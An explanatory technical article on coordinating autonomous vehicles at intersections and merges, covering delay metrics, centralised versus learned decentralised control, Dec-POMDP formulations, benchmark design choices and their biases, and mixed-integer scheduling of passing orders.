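# Coordinating autonomous vehicles at intersections and merges: central controllers and learned decentralised policies

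## The problem of sharing a junction

When several self-driving vehicles approach the same junction, they need a way to settle which goes first. Traffic lights, stop signs and priority rules do this for human drivers. For self-driving vehicles, researchers have proposed replacements ranging from a single computer that plans every crossing to a rule inside each vehicle that responds to surrounding traffic. Engineers call this coordination autonomous intersection management where paths cross, and cooperative merging where two streams of traffic join.

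Suppose two cars, each 5 m long and 2 m wide, are driving at 10 m/s on paths that cross at right angles. The paths overlap in a square 2 m on a side. This square is a conflict zone, a stretch of road that two or more planned paths share, so that vehicles must use it at different times. A car occupies the zone from when its front bumper enters until its rear bumper leaves, which takes 7 m of travel, or 0.7 seconds. If both cars are due at the same moment, one has to arrive at least 0.7 seconds later, and a safety margin might bring the delay to a full second. A car warned 100 m out can lose that second by averaging about 9.1 m/s instead of 10, but a car warned only in the last few metres has to stop.

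Early warning usually needs a radio link. A connected autonomous vehicle (CAV) is a self-driving vehicle that can exchange messages with other vehicles or roadside equipment. Klimke, Völz and Buchholz (2023) point out in *Automatic Intersection Management in Mixed Traffic* that many cars at real junctions will not be CAVs for a long time. Studies therefore report a penetration rate, the share of vehicles in the scene that are connected and under control, with people driving the rest. They also report fleet size, the number of vehicles under coordination in the scene at once. In *CoopDistill*, for example, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran scenes of six to twelve vehicles at penetration rates of 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. In a scene with a fixed number of vehicles, the two rise together, so a change in the results may come from either.

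The commonest measure of efficiency is delay: a vehicle's travel time minus the time it would have needed on an empty road. Fang and colleagues compute the average over the $N$ vehicles in a scene as

$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\;t_i-\frac{\ell_i}{v_{\max}}\right)$$

where $t_i$ is the time vehicle $i$ takes to clear the junction, $\ell_i$ the length of its route and $v_{\max}$ the speed limit. A car with a 120 m route and a limit of 10 m/s needs 12 seconds at best; if it clears after 19, its delay is 7. Two details of the formula matter when reading results. A car that has to slow for a bend shows some delay even on an empty road, because the formula assumes the speed limit throughout. And a vehicle that never gets through counts as if it had cleared at the time limit of the test, so the delay that researchers report for a jammed junction depends partly on when they stopped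 the clock.

### Crossing and merging

Zhong, Nejad and Lee (2020), in *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management*, define a conflict point as the place where two vehicle trajectories intersect, and count 16 at a standard four-way intersection. The US Federal Highway Administration counts 32 because it includes eight points where streams merge and eight where they diverge. A roundabout has eight in all, according to design guidance from the North Carolina Department of Transportation. The guidance treats each point as a source of both crashes and delay, since drivers often avoid collisions there by braking or stopping.

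At an intersection, the cars' paths cross and then separate, so once the first car's rear bumper has left the conflict zone, its speed no longer matters to the car crossing behind it. A merge puts both cars into one lane, so they can still collide after the point where the lanes join. Suppose a car leaves a ramp at 15 m/s, 20 m ahead of a car on the main road doing 25 m/s. The gap closes at 10 m/s and is gone in two seconds unless the second car brakes or the first accelerates hard. If the second car brakes, the cars behind it may have to brake too. *Merging Control Strategies of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles at Freeway On-Ramps* (Zhu, Easa and Gao, 2022) describes ramps as typical bottlenecks because entering vehicles can disturb the whole main-line flow. An order and a set of time slots can be enough to coordinate an intersection, but a rule for a merge must also produce suitable speeds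 and spacing.

In another respect, the merge is simpler. Cars in a single lane cannot overtake, so the only decision is how to interleave two queues, and with three cars in each there are 20 possible orders. Four queues of three cars at a four-way intersection have 369,600. Many of those orders are equivalent in practice because cars whose paths do not conflict can cross together, but the intersection still has far more distinct orders than the merge.

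The tests by Fang and colleagues are consistent with this. A rule that gives road space in order of request got every vehicle through in all of the merging episodes but in only 60 percent of the intersection episodes. A learned policy did so in 100 percent of the merging episodes and 78.5 percent of the intersection episodes. Although the order-of-request rule succeeded more often at the merge, its average delay was almost the same in both layouts, at about 16 seconds. The comparison is rough because the layouts also differed in geometry and number of vehicles, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a result from one layout holds in the other.

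### Who decides, on what information, and by what kind of rule

Under centralised control, a single controller receives the state of all controlled vehicles and commands each of them. Under a decentralised policy, each vehicle chooses its own action based on its own observations and any messages it receives. Real systems often mix the two. *Demonstration of a Time-Efficient Mobility System Using a Scaled Smart City* classifies an approach as centralised if a single controller decides at least one task for all vehicles. The best-known scheme is centralised only by this loose definition. In *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, Dresner and Stone (2008) put a computer at the junction that accepts or refuses requests for road space, while software in each car does the driving. They kept the cars autonomous on purpose, arguing that full central control would need massive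 computing power and create a single point of failure.

Central and decentralised control differ in who makes the decisions. Either can use more or less information, and either can follow a rule that engineers wrote or one that a learning algorithm found. Discussions of the subject often conflate these three distinctions.

VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Replacing the Stop Sign*, designed a scheme with no computer at the junction. Each car within 75 m repeatedly broadcasts a claim giving its lane, its turn, and the times at which it will enter and leave. A car may not enter while another car's claim outranks its own. A car already waiting at the junction outranks one that is moving. Between moving cars with conflicting claims, the one with the earlier exit time has priority, and between waiting cars, the one on the right does. If there is still a tie, a car going straight has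 priority over one that is turning, and then the lower vehicle identification number decides. Every car applies the same ranking to the same messages, so they all arrive at the same order. The decision is decentralised, but each car has information about every other car as long as the messages get through.

The planner that Klimke and colleagues built in 2023 is the reverse case. It is central, since one neural network outputs the accelerations of all the automated vehicles, but much of the scene is hidden from it. Human drivers do not announce where they will turn, and they may change plans with no outward sign. The planner is also learned, which shows that central control does not require hand-written rules. In an earlier paper on fully automated traffic, *Cooperative Behavior Planning for Automated Driving Using Graph Neural Networks* (2022), Klimke, Völz and Buchholz argued for keeping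 a learned planner central because separate learners would have to invent a way to signal to one another through their driving, even though a radio link is available.

That choice scales poorly. Amato (2024) notes in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that the combined set of actions and observations a central learner must handle grows exponentially with the number of agents.

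| | Rule designed by engineers | Rule learned by trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| **Central decision** | Reservation manager of Dresner and Stone | Joint planner of Klimke and colleagues |
| **Decentralised decision** | Claim broadcasts of VanMiddlesworth and colleagues | Learned baseline policies in the tests by Fang and colleagues |

The usual comparison is between the top left and bottom right cells of this table. The second moves the decision from one computer to many and replaces a designed rule with a learned one, so a difference in delay or collisions cannot be attributed to either change alone. The information available to the decision-makers often changes too, which the table does not show. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) reports that a central system did better on efficiency, safety and comfort than cars running Autoware, an open-source driving program,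 each using its own local perception. Those cars lacked the central system's view of the whole junction, so the advantage may have come from having one decision-maker or from having more information.

There is some evidence that a better view of the traffic helps by itself. Klimke and colleagues describe a test site in the German city of Ulm where buildings hide the priority road from a side street. A car relying on its own sensors had to brake hard before it could enter safely. When a roadside server sent it data about the traffic, the same car still made its own decision but could join smoothly if there was a gap.

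Some recent systems do not fit any one cell. In *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Lifshits, Bilik and Katz (2026) train a central "Master" network that observes all vehicles and broadcasts four numbers. The cars cannot observe one another directly, so each picks an action using these numbers and its own position and velocity. When the researchers replaced the four numbers with zeros, the average reward per episode fell from 56.6 to −304.7, which shows that the cars need the central broadcast to choose sensible actions. In CoopDistill, a learned policy proposes a manoeuvre for each car, and a joint check then compares the combined proposal with the output of a conventional optimiser before any car moves. It would be misleading to call either system decentralised without qualification.

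### One vehicle's decision in formal terms

Research on learned control describes a car approaching a junction in terms of states, observations and actions. The **state** is the full description of the scene at one moment. In the model used by Lifshits and colleagues, it consists of the position and velocity of every vehicle, or 20 numbers for five vehicles. An **observation** is the information about the state that the car receives, which may be incomplete or noisy. For example, a van hidden behind a building is part of the state but not of the observation. An **action** is something the car can do next. In the Lifshits model, the car chooses once a second whether to raise or lower its target speed by 5 m/s.

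A **policy** is the rule that turns observations into actions. The **reward** is a number that scores what happened. Lifshits and colleagues give a car 50 points for crossing and deduct 300 for a collision and 5 for each time step in which neither happens. A car that crosses on its eighth step ends with 15 points, one that crashes on its third step ends with −310, and one that fails to cross in the 50 steps allowed ends with −250. The designers thus ranked never crossing above crashing, and a different choice of numbers could reverse that order.

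With several vehicles, the standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato builds it from nine components.

At a junction, $\mathbb{I}$ is the set of $n$ controlled vehicles, $\mathbb{S}$ is the set of possible states, and $\mathbb{A}_i$ is the set of actions available to vehicle $i$. The transition function $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$ gives the probability that the scene moves from state $s$ to $s'$ when the vehicles take the joint action $\mathbf{a}$. These probabilities also reflect how human drivers might behave. $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ is a single reward for the whole team. $\mathbb{O}_i$ is the set of observations that vehicle $i$ can receive, and $O$ gives their probabilities. The horizon $\mathcal{H}$ is the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

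A solution is a joint policy, with one local policy $\pi_i$ per vehicle, that maximises the expected total reward. Each local policy maps the vehicle's history $h_i$, meaning its past observations and actions, to its next action. The history matters because the vehicle may need to account for a car that it saw earlier but that is now hidden behind a lorry. Policies that use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, as Amato notes, though in simple problems they may perform just as well.

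Traffic fits the model imperfectly. Vehicles come and go, but $n$ is fixed, so Lifshits and colleagues reserve five slots and fill the empty ones with zeros. They also give each car its own reward and maximise the sum, whereas the strict definition has one shared reward. A shared reward is a substantial assumption for cars with different owners, each of whom would like to go first.

In this model, if every vehicle observed the full state, a single solution could cover the whole group, with each vehicle carrying out its own part. The traffic would move the same way whether one computer calculated that solution or each car repeated the calculation, provided all the cars broke ties in the same way. The claim broadcasts of VanMiddlesworth and colleagues come close to this, but lost messages leave cars with different information about the junction, and the two approaches are then no longer equivalent.

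The problem is far harder with partial observations. In Amato's rough count, one vehicle has $|\mathbb{A}_i|^{|\mathbb{O}_i|^{\mathcal{H}}}$ possible policies. With two actions, two observations ("clear" and "blocked") and three steps, that is $2^8$, or 256. Five such vehicles have about 1.1 trillion joint policies. With ten steps, a single vehicle has $2^{1024}$ policies, a 309-digit number. In the worst case, the effort of finding the best joint policy grows doubly exponentially, whereas it grows only polynomially with the size of the system when the problem is fully observed. Nobody solves the partially observed problem exactly for realistic junctions, and researchers instead use learning to look for good policies.

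Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several decision-makers together by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Each learns while the others are also changing, which Donatus, Ter and Udekwe (2025) count among MARL's main difficulties in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems*. In centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), the decision-makers learn with access to joint information, usually in a simulator, and then act using only local information. Amato observes that the term has never had a formal definition, and authors stretch it. Lifshits and colleagues apply it to their system even though its Master still observes every vehicle while the cars are driving.

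### From traffic lights to learned policies

A traffic light separates groups of vehicles by holding one stream while another passes, and it can hold a lone car even when there is no other traffic. Early work on automation covered merging as well as crossing; *Demonstration of a Time-Efficient Mobility System* describes Athans's work on merging manoeuvres as one of the very early efforts. Work on intersections shifted in 2004, when Dresner and Stone proposed in *Multiagent Traffic Management* that cars reserve road space in advance, so that the junction could separate individual vehicles instead of whole streams. In their 2008 simulations, this caused much less delay than traffic lights or stop signs. When Zhong and colleagues surveyed the field in 2020, most schemes still served vehicles in order of arrival or request, as the early ones had.

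Learned methods came later. By 2023, there were enough of them for Hua, Qi and colleagues to review policies for ramp merges, lane changes and intersections without signals in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control*. They listed the gap between simulation and real roads among the unsolved problems. Klimke and colleagues described their 2023 planner as, to their knowledge, the first learned intersection manager for traffic that includes human drivers. Hand-designed central schedulers are still in use. In *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026), a central controller schedules one-tenth-scale cars so that they cross without stopping.

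## How a coordination benchmark is built

A coordination benchmark is a set of simulated traffic scenes, with rules for running a controller in them and scoring the result. Its designers must choose the road, the cars, the human drivers, the starting positions, what each controller can see, how long it has, and how to average the outcomes. Most of these choices can favour one kind of controller over another, sometimes unintentionally. The tests of CoopDistill are a good example because Fang and colleagues published most of the settings in an appendix.

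### Roads, cars and human drivers

Fang and colleagues test a merge, a roundabout and an intersection without signals. The layout determines the number of conflict points and whether cars can get round one another. On a narrow approach, a controller can only decide when each car goes, which suits a central scheduler. On a wider one, a controller that can also steer has more options. Fang and colleagues' central reference planner only accelerates and brakes cars along fixed paths, whereas their learned policy can also shift a car sideways by up to 3 m at the intersection, which is enough to pass a stopped car 1.9 m wide. Some of the learned policy's advantage over the reference may therefore come from its ability to move cars sideways, and that advantage would shrink on a road without room to do so.

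The next choice is how the cars move. At the intersection, they can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at up to 4 m/s², with a speed limit of 8 m/s. A car at the limit needs 8 m to stop. The simulator advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, but the controllers decide only every 0.5 seconds, in which time a car at the limit travels 4 m. The program checks for overlapping cars five times per simulation step, or every 16 cm at full speed. A coarser check could miss two corners clipping each other, which would help policies that send cars through small gaps. These policies also benefit if cars carry out every command exactly, because no car brakes late.

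Most simulated human drivers follow some version of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a driver's acceleration $a$ from the driver's speed $v$ and the gap $s$ to the car ahead:

$$a=\alpha\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad s^*=s_0+\max\left(0,\;vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{\alpha\beta}}\right)$$

Here $v_0$ is the driver's desired speed, $T$ the preferred time gap, $s_0$ the minimum distance, $\Delta v$ the speed at which the gap is closing, $\alpha$ the maximum acceleration, $\beta$ a comfortable braking rate, and $\delta$ a constant, usually 4. If a driver wants to travel at 7 m/s and prefers a gap of 1.5 seconds plus 2 m, but is following another car with both at 5 m/s, the desired gap $s^*$ is 9.5 m. At an actual gap of 19 m, the driver accelerates at about half the maximum rate, and at 9.5 m, the driver brakes gently.

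The human drivers in the CoopDistill tests resemble this model, with an added rule for yielding where paths conflict. At the intersection, their desired speeds range from 5.5 to 7.5 m/s and their time gaps from 1.1 to 1.9 seconds. *IntersectionZoo* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2025) fits the IDM's parameters to drone recordings of real traffic, separately for cars and heavy vehicles. *Nocturne* (Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2022) instead replays recorded human journeys. A replayed car follows its recorded path whatever the others do, so a controller cannot get it to give way and will crash if it relies on human drivers to brake.

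Simulated drivers that follow a formula are easier to predict than real ones. This helps any controller that simulates the next few seconds before acting, especially if its predictions use the same formula as the simulator. It can also help a learned policy, which may learn over thousands of trials that the simulated drivers always yield to a car that cuts in. CoopDistill has both a learned policy and a check that simulates 3 seconds ahead. Fang and colleagues leave uncertain driver responses to future work.

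### Generating the scenes

To make a training scene for the intersection, Fang and colleagues place four to eight vehicles on the approaches at time zero. Each vehicle is equally likely to come from any approach, and it turns left with probability 0.30, goes straight with probability 0.45 and turns right with probability 0.25. In dense scenes, vehicles start 23 to 40 m from the junction entry at 2.5 to 4.0 m/s. In ordinary scenes, they start 28 to 75 m away at 3.0 to 6.0 m/s. Vehicles in the same lane start at least 13 m apart.

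These ranges determine how much the vehicles get in one another's way. At constant speed, a vehicle in a dense scene would reach the entry about 6 to 16 seconds after the start, so as many as eight arrive within a 10-second window. The window in an ordinary scene is about twice as long. Starting distance also matters, because a controller that assigns arrival times in advance can do little with a car 23 m away but can use a long approach to adjust speeds early and avoid stops.

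Every vehicle is present at the start, so no new traffic joins the queues. A controller that holds one road for 20 seconds delays only the few cars already on it, whereas at a real junction more cars would queue behind them. Fang and colleagues plan to add continuous arrivals in later work.

The generator then picks which vehicles are CAVs, rounding the number of CAVs to a whole number. In a scene with six vehicles, a nominal penetration rate of 75 percent means five CAVs, or 83 percent. The test scenes contain six to eight vehicles at the intersection, eight at the merge and eight to ten at the roundabout, although Fang and colleagues give a wider range of six to twelve in their main text.

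### Selecting hard scenes

Random scenes often contain little to coordinate. For example, two cars going straight in opposite directions never cross paths, so a controller learns nothing useful from them. For the intersection test, Fang and colleagues therefore filtered 360 candidate scenes from three families: small changes to one layout with many conflicts, variations in topology, and independently drawn arrivals. They kept a scene only if vehicles occupied at least three approaches, at least five pairs of vehicles had conflicting routes, and at least two of those pairs included a CAV. The smallest scenes have six vehicles, which form 15 pairs, so at least a third of the pairs in those scenes must conflict.

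The benchmark's designers then ran their central reference controller on the candidate scenes. They aimed to include 24 scenes in which it failed, and filled the remaining places with the scenes it completed most slowly, while balancing the three families. This gave 120 layouts for the tests at penetration rates of 50, 75 and 100 percent. They did not use the results of learned policies to choose the scenes.

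Selecting difficult encounters makes differences between controllers easier to detect, since almost any method can handle easy traffic. But the average delay then describes only those encounters, so it doesn't estimate the delay a driver would face at an ordinary junction.

Choosing test scenes because a particular controller fails in them lowers that controller's score. Suppose controllers A and B each fail in 24 of 360 candidate scenes, and their failures are unrelated. If the designers choose 120 test scenes that include all of A's failures, A succeeds in 80 percent of them. Only about eight of B's failures fall in those scenes, so B succeeds in 93 percent, although the two are equally good on the full set. In practice, the distortion is smaller because very complicated scenes are hard for any controller, so failures overlap. Reporting results on unselected scenes as well would show the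 size of the distortion.

A scene's difficulty also depends on who is driving. The reference got every vehicle through at 100 percent penetration, even though the selection had favoured scenes that were difficult for it. Fang and colleagues separately generated and screened another set of layouts for the 25 percent tests, so any change in the results between 25 and 50 percent reflects different scenes as well as more CAVs.

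### Information, time and opponents

In the CoopDistill intersection tests, each CAV's learned policy receives the car's own position, speed and route, plus the relative position and velocity of the four nearest vehicles within 80 m that have not yet cleared. In an eight-vehicle scene, the policy therefore receives no direct data on at least three of the other seven. However, it also receives a recommended acceleration, which the central reference planner calculates for the car from the joint state of the traffic. This recommendation can carry some information about the missing vehicles, so the test is weak evidence of how well a car could coordinate using only its own sensors.

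Nocturne limits what a vehicle can see much more strictly, to a cone 120 degrees wide and 80 m deep that other vehicles can block. The cone can rotate, as when a driver turns their head. Vehicles may share any information during training, but at test time a policy may use only map data and what its own vehicle can observe. These rules suit centralised training with decentralised execution, and they exclude central controllers and any scheme based on radio messages. Tests that deliver every message instantly favour central controllers, which depend more on their radio links than cars with their own sensors do. Fang and colleagues have not yet studied communication delays.

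Every test also needs a time limit. Vinitsky and colleagues give vehicles 8 seconds to reach their goals and explain that without a limit, a policy could solve every scene by creeping forward. Fang and colleagues allow 60 seconds at the intersection. A short limit favours assertive driving and counts a slow policy as a failure, while a long one allows cautious driving and records slowness only as delay. The limit also exposes deadlock, a state in which vehicles wait for one another and none can proceed, because nothing else in the simulation would end it.

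Computing time is easy to overlook in a benchmark. If the simulated traffic pauses while the controller computes, a planner that needs 3 seconds per decision scores as well as one that needs 3 milliseconds. This mainly benefits central planners, whose computation grows with every added vehicle.

The choice of baselines, the methods a new policy is compared with, matters as much as the choice of scenes. Fang and colleagues compare CoopDistill with six: their central reference, a first-come-first-served reservation scheme, an auction for road space, a planner based on bargaining, and two learned policies. They wrote their own versions of all six, using the same vehicle dynamics and test scenes. Differences in the simulated cars therefore cannot explain the results, but a baseline may perform worse than its inventors' version if it was tuned less. None of the six is an upper bound on what a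 central controller could achieve, so beating them does not show how much delay a better plan could still remove.

### Metrics

Suppose a test contains $M$ scenes, and that $n_s$ of the $N_s$ vehicles in scene $s$ reach their destinations in time. Fang and colleagues define three of their measures as

$$\text{Success}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{s}S_s,\qquad \text{Collision}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{s}C_s,\qquad \text{Clearance}=\frac{\sum_s n_s}{\sum_s N_s}$$

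$S_s$ is 1 if every vehicle clears the scene within the limit without colliding, leaving the road or exceeding its physical limits, and 0 otherwise. $C_s$ is 1 if a CAV is involved in a collision. Success is measured per scene and clearance per vehicle, so the two can differ widely. If one car in eight gets stuck in every scene, clearance is 87.5 percent and success is zero.

The collision measure leaves out crashes between two human-driven cars, although these make a scene unsuccessful. If a CAV brakes so abruptly that two human-driven cars behind it collide, the collision rate does not rise. Researchers also count collisions in different units. Vinitsky and colleagues report the share of vehicles that hit another vehicle or the road edge, while some other studies report the share of scenes with a collision between vehicles. If two cars collide in each of 10 scenes out of 100, with eight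 vehicles per scene, the rate is 10 percent by scene but 2.5 percent by vehicle.

Throughput is the number of vehicles that cross during an episode. It is most useful when traffic keeps arriving. In a scene with eight vehicles and no new arrivals, every controller that clears the scene scores eight. Controllers also get the same score when traffic arrives continuously but is light, because none can pass more vehicles than arrive.

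Fang and colleagues average delay, as defined earlier, over all vehicles in all scenes, and count a vehicle that does not finish as having taken the full 60 seconds. The table shows why this matters by comparing three policies for four CAVs with 64 m routes and a speed limit of 8 m/s, so that each needs at least 8 seconds.

| Policy | Clearing times | Collision | Clearance | Delay of finished cars | Delay of all cars |
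|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every car waits | none | 0% | 0% | undefined | 52 s |
| One car crosses, three wait | 10 s | 0% | 25% | 2 s | 39.5 s |
| All cross in turn | 10, 13, 16 and 19 s | 0% | 100% | 6.5 s | 6.5 s |

A policy that always waits avoids every collision but is useless. If researchers averaged delay only over the cars that finished, the policy that strands three cars would seem to have less than a third of the delay of the one that gets all four through. Averaging over all four cars ranks the policies sensibly, but the average delay at a jammed junction still depends on the time limit. With a limit of 120 seconds, it would rise from 39.5 to 84.5 seconds even if every car drove the same way. Delay figures are therefore hard to interpret without the clearance rate and time limit.

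### Separating training from testing

A learned policy can memorise the scenes it trains on, so Fang and colleagues keep their test scenes out of training and use a separate set to choose which saved version of a policy to test. But the test uses the same intersection and the same kind of simulated driver as training, so it shows that the policy can handle new vehicle arrivals, not whether it can handle new roads. A hand-designed planner performs almost as well on a new road, so testing only on familiar roads favours learned policies.

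CoopDistill also trains on some scenes chosen in much the same way as the hard test scenes. A quarter of its episodes, rising to half during training, come from 32 scenes on which the central reference planner did badly, so the policy gets extra practice in repairing that planner's failures. The planner's failures and slowest successes also make up much of the intersection test. No scene appears in both sets, but the similar selection probably gives CoopDistill an advantage that it would lack on randomly chosen traffic.

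In Nocturne, policies trained on a small number of scenes did better on those scenes than on new ones, but the difference disappeared with 10,000 training scenes. Jayawardana and colleagues allow a tougher test, in which policies are trained in one city and tested in another. Policies trained in Salt Lake City performed poorly in Atlanta. The researchers also trained each algorithm from four random starting points and selected the best resulting policy during evaluation, which favours algorithms with erratic results. For the main intersection test of CoopDistill, Fang and colleagues report a model from a single training seed, so the variation between runs is unknown.

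### What the main platforms test

Flow, the earliest of four influential platforms, connects learning algorithms to traffic simulators. Its merge task, from 2018, joins two single-lane roads into one. Some vehicles are automated, and the IDM controls the rest. The aim is to control the automated vehicles so that they dissolve the congestion that forms where the roads meet. Vehicles enter and leave throughout, so queues can grow in a way they cannot with a fixed set of cars.

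Vinitsky (2022), in *From sim-to-real*, describes how the team evaluated learning algorithms on the Flow tasks with a single controller driving all the automated vehicles. The merge task's central reference is therefore a learned controller. Wright and Horowitz (2019) explain in *Attentional Policies for Cross-Context Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that its neural network has a fixed number of slots for vehicles. When there are fewer vehicles than slots, the program fills the empty slots with zeros. When there are more, some automated vehicles receive no commands, so the controller is weakest in heavy traffic. Wright and Horowitz called it a full-knowledge reference, meaning a central controller with more information than deployed vehicles would have, and their decentralised policy outperformed it.

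Nocturne, a 2022 benchmark, tests whether vehicles with a limited view can reach the places that human drivers reached. Its 134,453 short scenes come from data that the robotaxi company Waymo recorded on real roads. Its designers left out scenes with traffic lights and removed pedestrians and cyclists. The benchmark compares policies with the recorded driving and has no central controller as a reference. Replaying the human journeys produces collisions for 4.9 percent of vehicles, presumably because of errors in the data, since real drivers crash far less often. The best learned policy collided in 20.3 percent of cases and reached 71.7 percent of its goals. Its results worsened sharply for vehicles whose paths crossed those of several others, which are the cases that matter most for coordination.

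IntersectionZoo covers 16,334 intersections with traffic lights in ten US cities, and its task is to reduce emissions. Because the lights mostly determine who goes first, the platform tests how smoothly vehicles approach a junction more than how they share it. Each controlled vehicle observes the signal's state and timing and the nearest vehicles in its own and adjacent lanes, and controls only its own acceleration. Jayawardana and colleagues noticed that vehicles could cut emissions by stopping at the start of an approach and blocking everyone behind them, so the benchmark penalises stopping.

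The benchmark's main score also guards against this trick, but it can hide failures. Wherever a policy lowers throughput or raises emissions on an approach, the benchmark replaces its result with that of human-like driving. Suppose human-like driving emits 100 g on each of two approaches, and a policy emits 90 g on one and 130 g on the other. Total emissions rise by 10 percent, but the policy is scored as a 5 percent reduction, because the second approach counts as 100 g. The score is fair if an operator could switch the policy off wherever it does harm. In Atlanta, the best learned method scored 4.47 percent, compared with 2.30 percent for a type of commercial system that adjusts speed to avoid idling at red lights. In Salt Lake City, the same learned method scored zero. The platform supplies human-like driving and the speed-adjustment system as baselines, but no centrally computed optimum.

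*MDrive* by Coscoy, Zhou and colleagues (2026) presents the newest of the four benchmarks. It has 225 closed-loop scenarios, in which a vehicle's actions change what happens next, whereas an open-loop test only compares the vehicle's output with a recording. Of these, 67 reconstruct real traffic logs and 46 come from an earlier set of negotiation problems. The other 112 focus on interactions such as motorway merges and intersection deadlocks. An AI agent generated 100 of those, and the remaining 12 follow types of pre-crash situation that the US road safety regulator has catalogued. In Mobility Lab's *MDrive* challenge, a public competition built on the benchmark, success means reaching the goal safely within the time limit, and a separate driving score combines success with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

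MDrive separates two ways vehicles can help one another, sharing what they see and negotiating what to do. A survey, *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), calls the benchmark's failure analyses useful because they distinguish between gains from shared perception and gains in the planning that follows. Coscoy and colleagues found that shared perception does not always lead to better planning, and that negotiation generally improves planning but harms it in complex, dense traffic. The planners they supply include single-vehicle systems, systems with shared perception, and one in which language models negotiate. None is a controller with full knowledge that commands every vehicle, so the benchmark can show whether cooperation beats driving alone, but not how close it comes to the best joint plan.

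| Platform | Main task | Yardstick | Central reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow merge (2018) | Dissolve congestion where two roads join | One learned controller for all automated vehicles | Yes, with a fixed number of vehicle slots |
| Nocturne (2022) | Reach recorded goals with a limited view | Replayed human driving | No |
| IntersectionZoo (2025) | Cut emissions at signalised intersections | Human-like driving and a speed-adjustment system | No |
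| MDrive (2026) | Drive safely with shared perception or negotiation | Single-vehicle planners | No |

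## How a central controller plans the crossing

A central controller decides the order in which vehicles use the conflict zone and the speed profile of each vehicle, meaning how fast it drives at every moment on the way. The controller can't fully evaluate an order until it has worked out how soon each vehicle could enter the zone under that order, which depends on the speeds. Computers find good speeds for a given order fairly easily. Finding a good order is harder because there can be billions of alternatives, and the main planning methods differ mostly in how they deal with this.

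### The optimisation problem

The usual aim is the lowest total delay. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperative Driving at Unsignalized Intersections Using Tree Search*, write it as

$$J=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(t_i-t_i^{\min}\right)$$

where $t_i$ is the time at which vehicle $i$ enters the conflict zone under the plan, and $t_i^{\min}$ is the earliest time it could get there at full acceleration with no other traffic. Unlike the delay formula of Fang and colleagues, this one charges nothing for the time a slow car needs to pick up speed.

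The plan also has to be one that the cars can carry out. Luo, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *A Computationally Efficient Bi-level Coordination Framework for CAVs at Unsignalized Intersections*, describe each car's motion by

$$\dot s_i=v_i,\qquad \dot v_i=u_i,\qquad 0\le v_i\le v_{\max},\qquad u_{\min}\le u_i\le u_{\max}$$

where $s_i$ is the distance travelled along a fixed path, $v_i$ the speed and $u_i$ the acceleration. If car $i$ follows car $j$ in the same lane, then $s_j(t)-s_i(t)\ge L$ at every moment, with $L$ set to 8 m in their tests. Finally, for two cars on conflicting paths, either $i$ leaves the zone before $j$ enters, or $j$ leaves before $i$ enters.

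The designer chooses how much road counts as one zone. Zhong and colleagues distinguish schemes that reserve the whole intersection for one vehicle, a set of tiles, single conflict points, or only the space the vehicle fills. This choice can matter as much as the quality of the search. For six cars, Luo and colleagues computed the best possible plan under a rule that cars on conflicting routes could not be inside the intersection together, and the last car left after 18.1 seconds. When they reserved only the stretches where two paths overlap, a faster but less exact planner got the last car out after 14.9 seconds.

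Minimising delay can leave more than one trajectory for a car to follow. In an example from *Managing connected and automated vehicles with flexible routing at "lane-allocation-free" intersections* (2020), two trajectories have the same delay, but one has the car block traffic halfway along the approach. The paper's planner therefore has a secondary objective that discourages such blocking.

### One binary variable per conflicting pair

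Standard solvers need constraints that all hold at once, and "either A goes first or B does" is not of that kind. *Semi-autonomous Intersection Collision Avoidance through Job-shop Scheduling* (2015) borrows a remedy from factory planning, where jobs compete for machines much as cars compete for conflict zones. Let $k_{ij}$ be 1 if car $i$ goes before car $j$ and 0 otherwise. Let $g$ be the required gap between their entries, and $M$ a large number. The choice then becomes two ordinary inequalities:

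$$t_j\ge t_i+g-M(1-k_{ij}),\qquad t_i\ge t_j+g-M\,k_{ij}$$

When $k_{ij}=1$, the left inequality makes car $j$ enter at least $g$ after car $i$, and the right one becomes so loose that any sensible schedule satisfies it. When $k_{ij}=0$, the right inequality makes car $i$ enter at least $g$ after car $j$, and the left one becomes loose. Cars in the same lane need no such variable because they cannot overtake.

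A problem that mixes whole-number variables with continuous ones is a mixed-integer program. If its objective and constraints are linear, it is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). If the objective contains squared terms, for example to penalise hard acceleration, it is a mixed-integer quadratic program (MIQP).

### Four cars and six orders

Suppose cars A1 and A2 are on one road and can reach the zone at 0 and 1.5 seconds, and cars B1 and B2 are on the crossing road and can reach it at 1 and 2.5 seconds. Cars must enter at least 1 second apart if they come from the same road and at least 3 seconds apart if they come from different roads. There are four conflicting pairs, so the program has four binary variables and 16 combinations of their values. Ten of these contradict the order of cars within a lane, and the other six are the possible passing orders.

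| Passing order | Entry times (s) | Total delay (s) | Last entry (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 | 0, 1.5, 4.5, 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| A1, B1, B2, A2 | 0, 3, 4, 7 | 9 | 7 |
| B1, B2, A1, A2 | 1, 2.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 10.5 | 6.5 |
| A1, B1, A2, B2 | 0, 3, 6, 9 | 13 | 9 |
| B1, A1, A2, B2 | 1, 4, 5, 8 | 13 | 8 |
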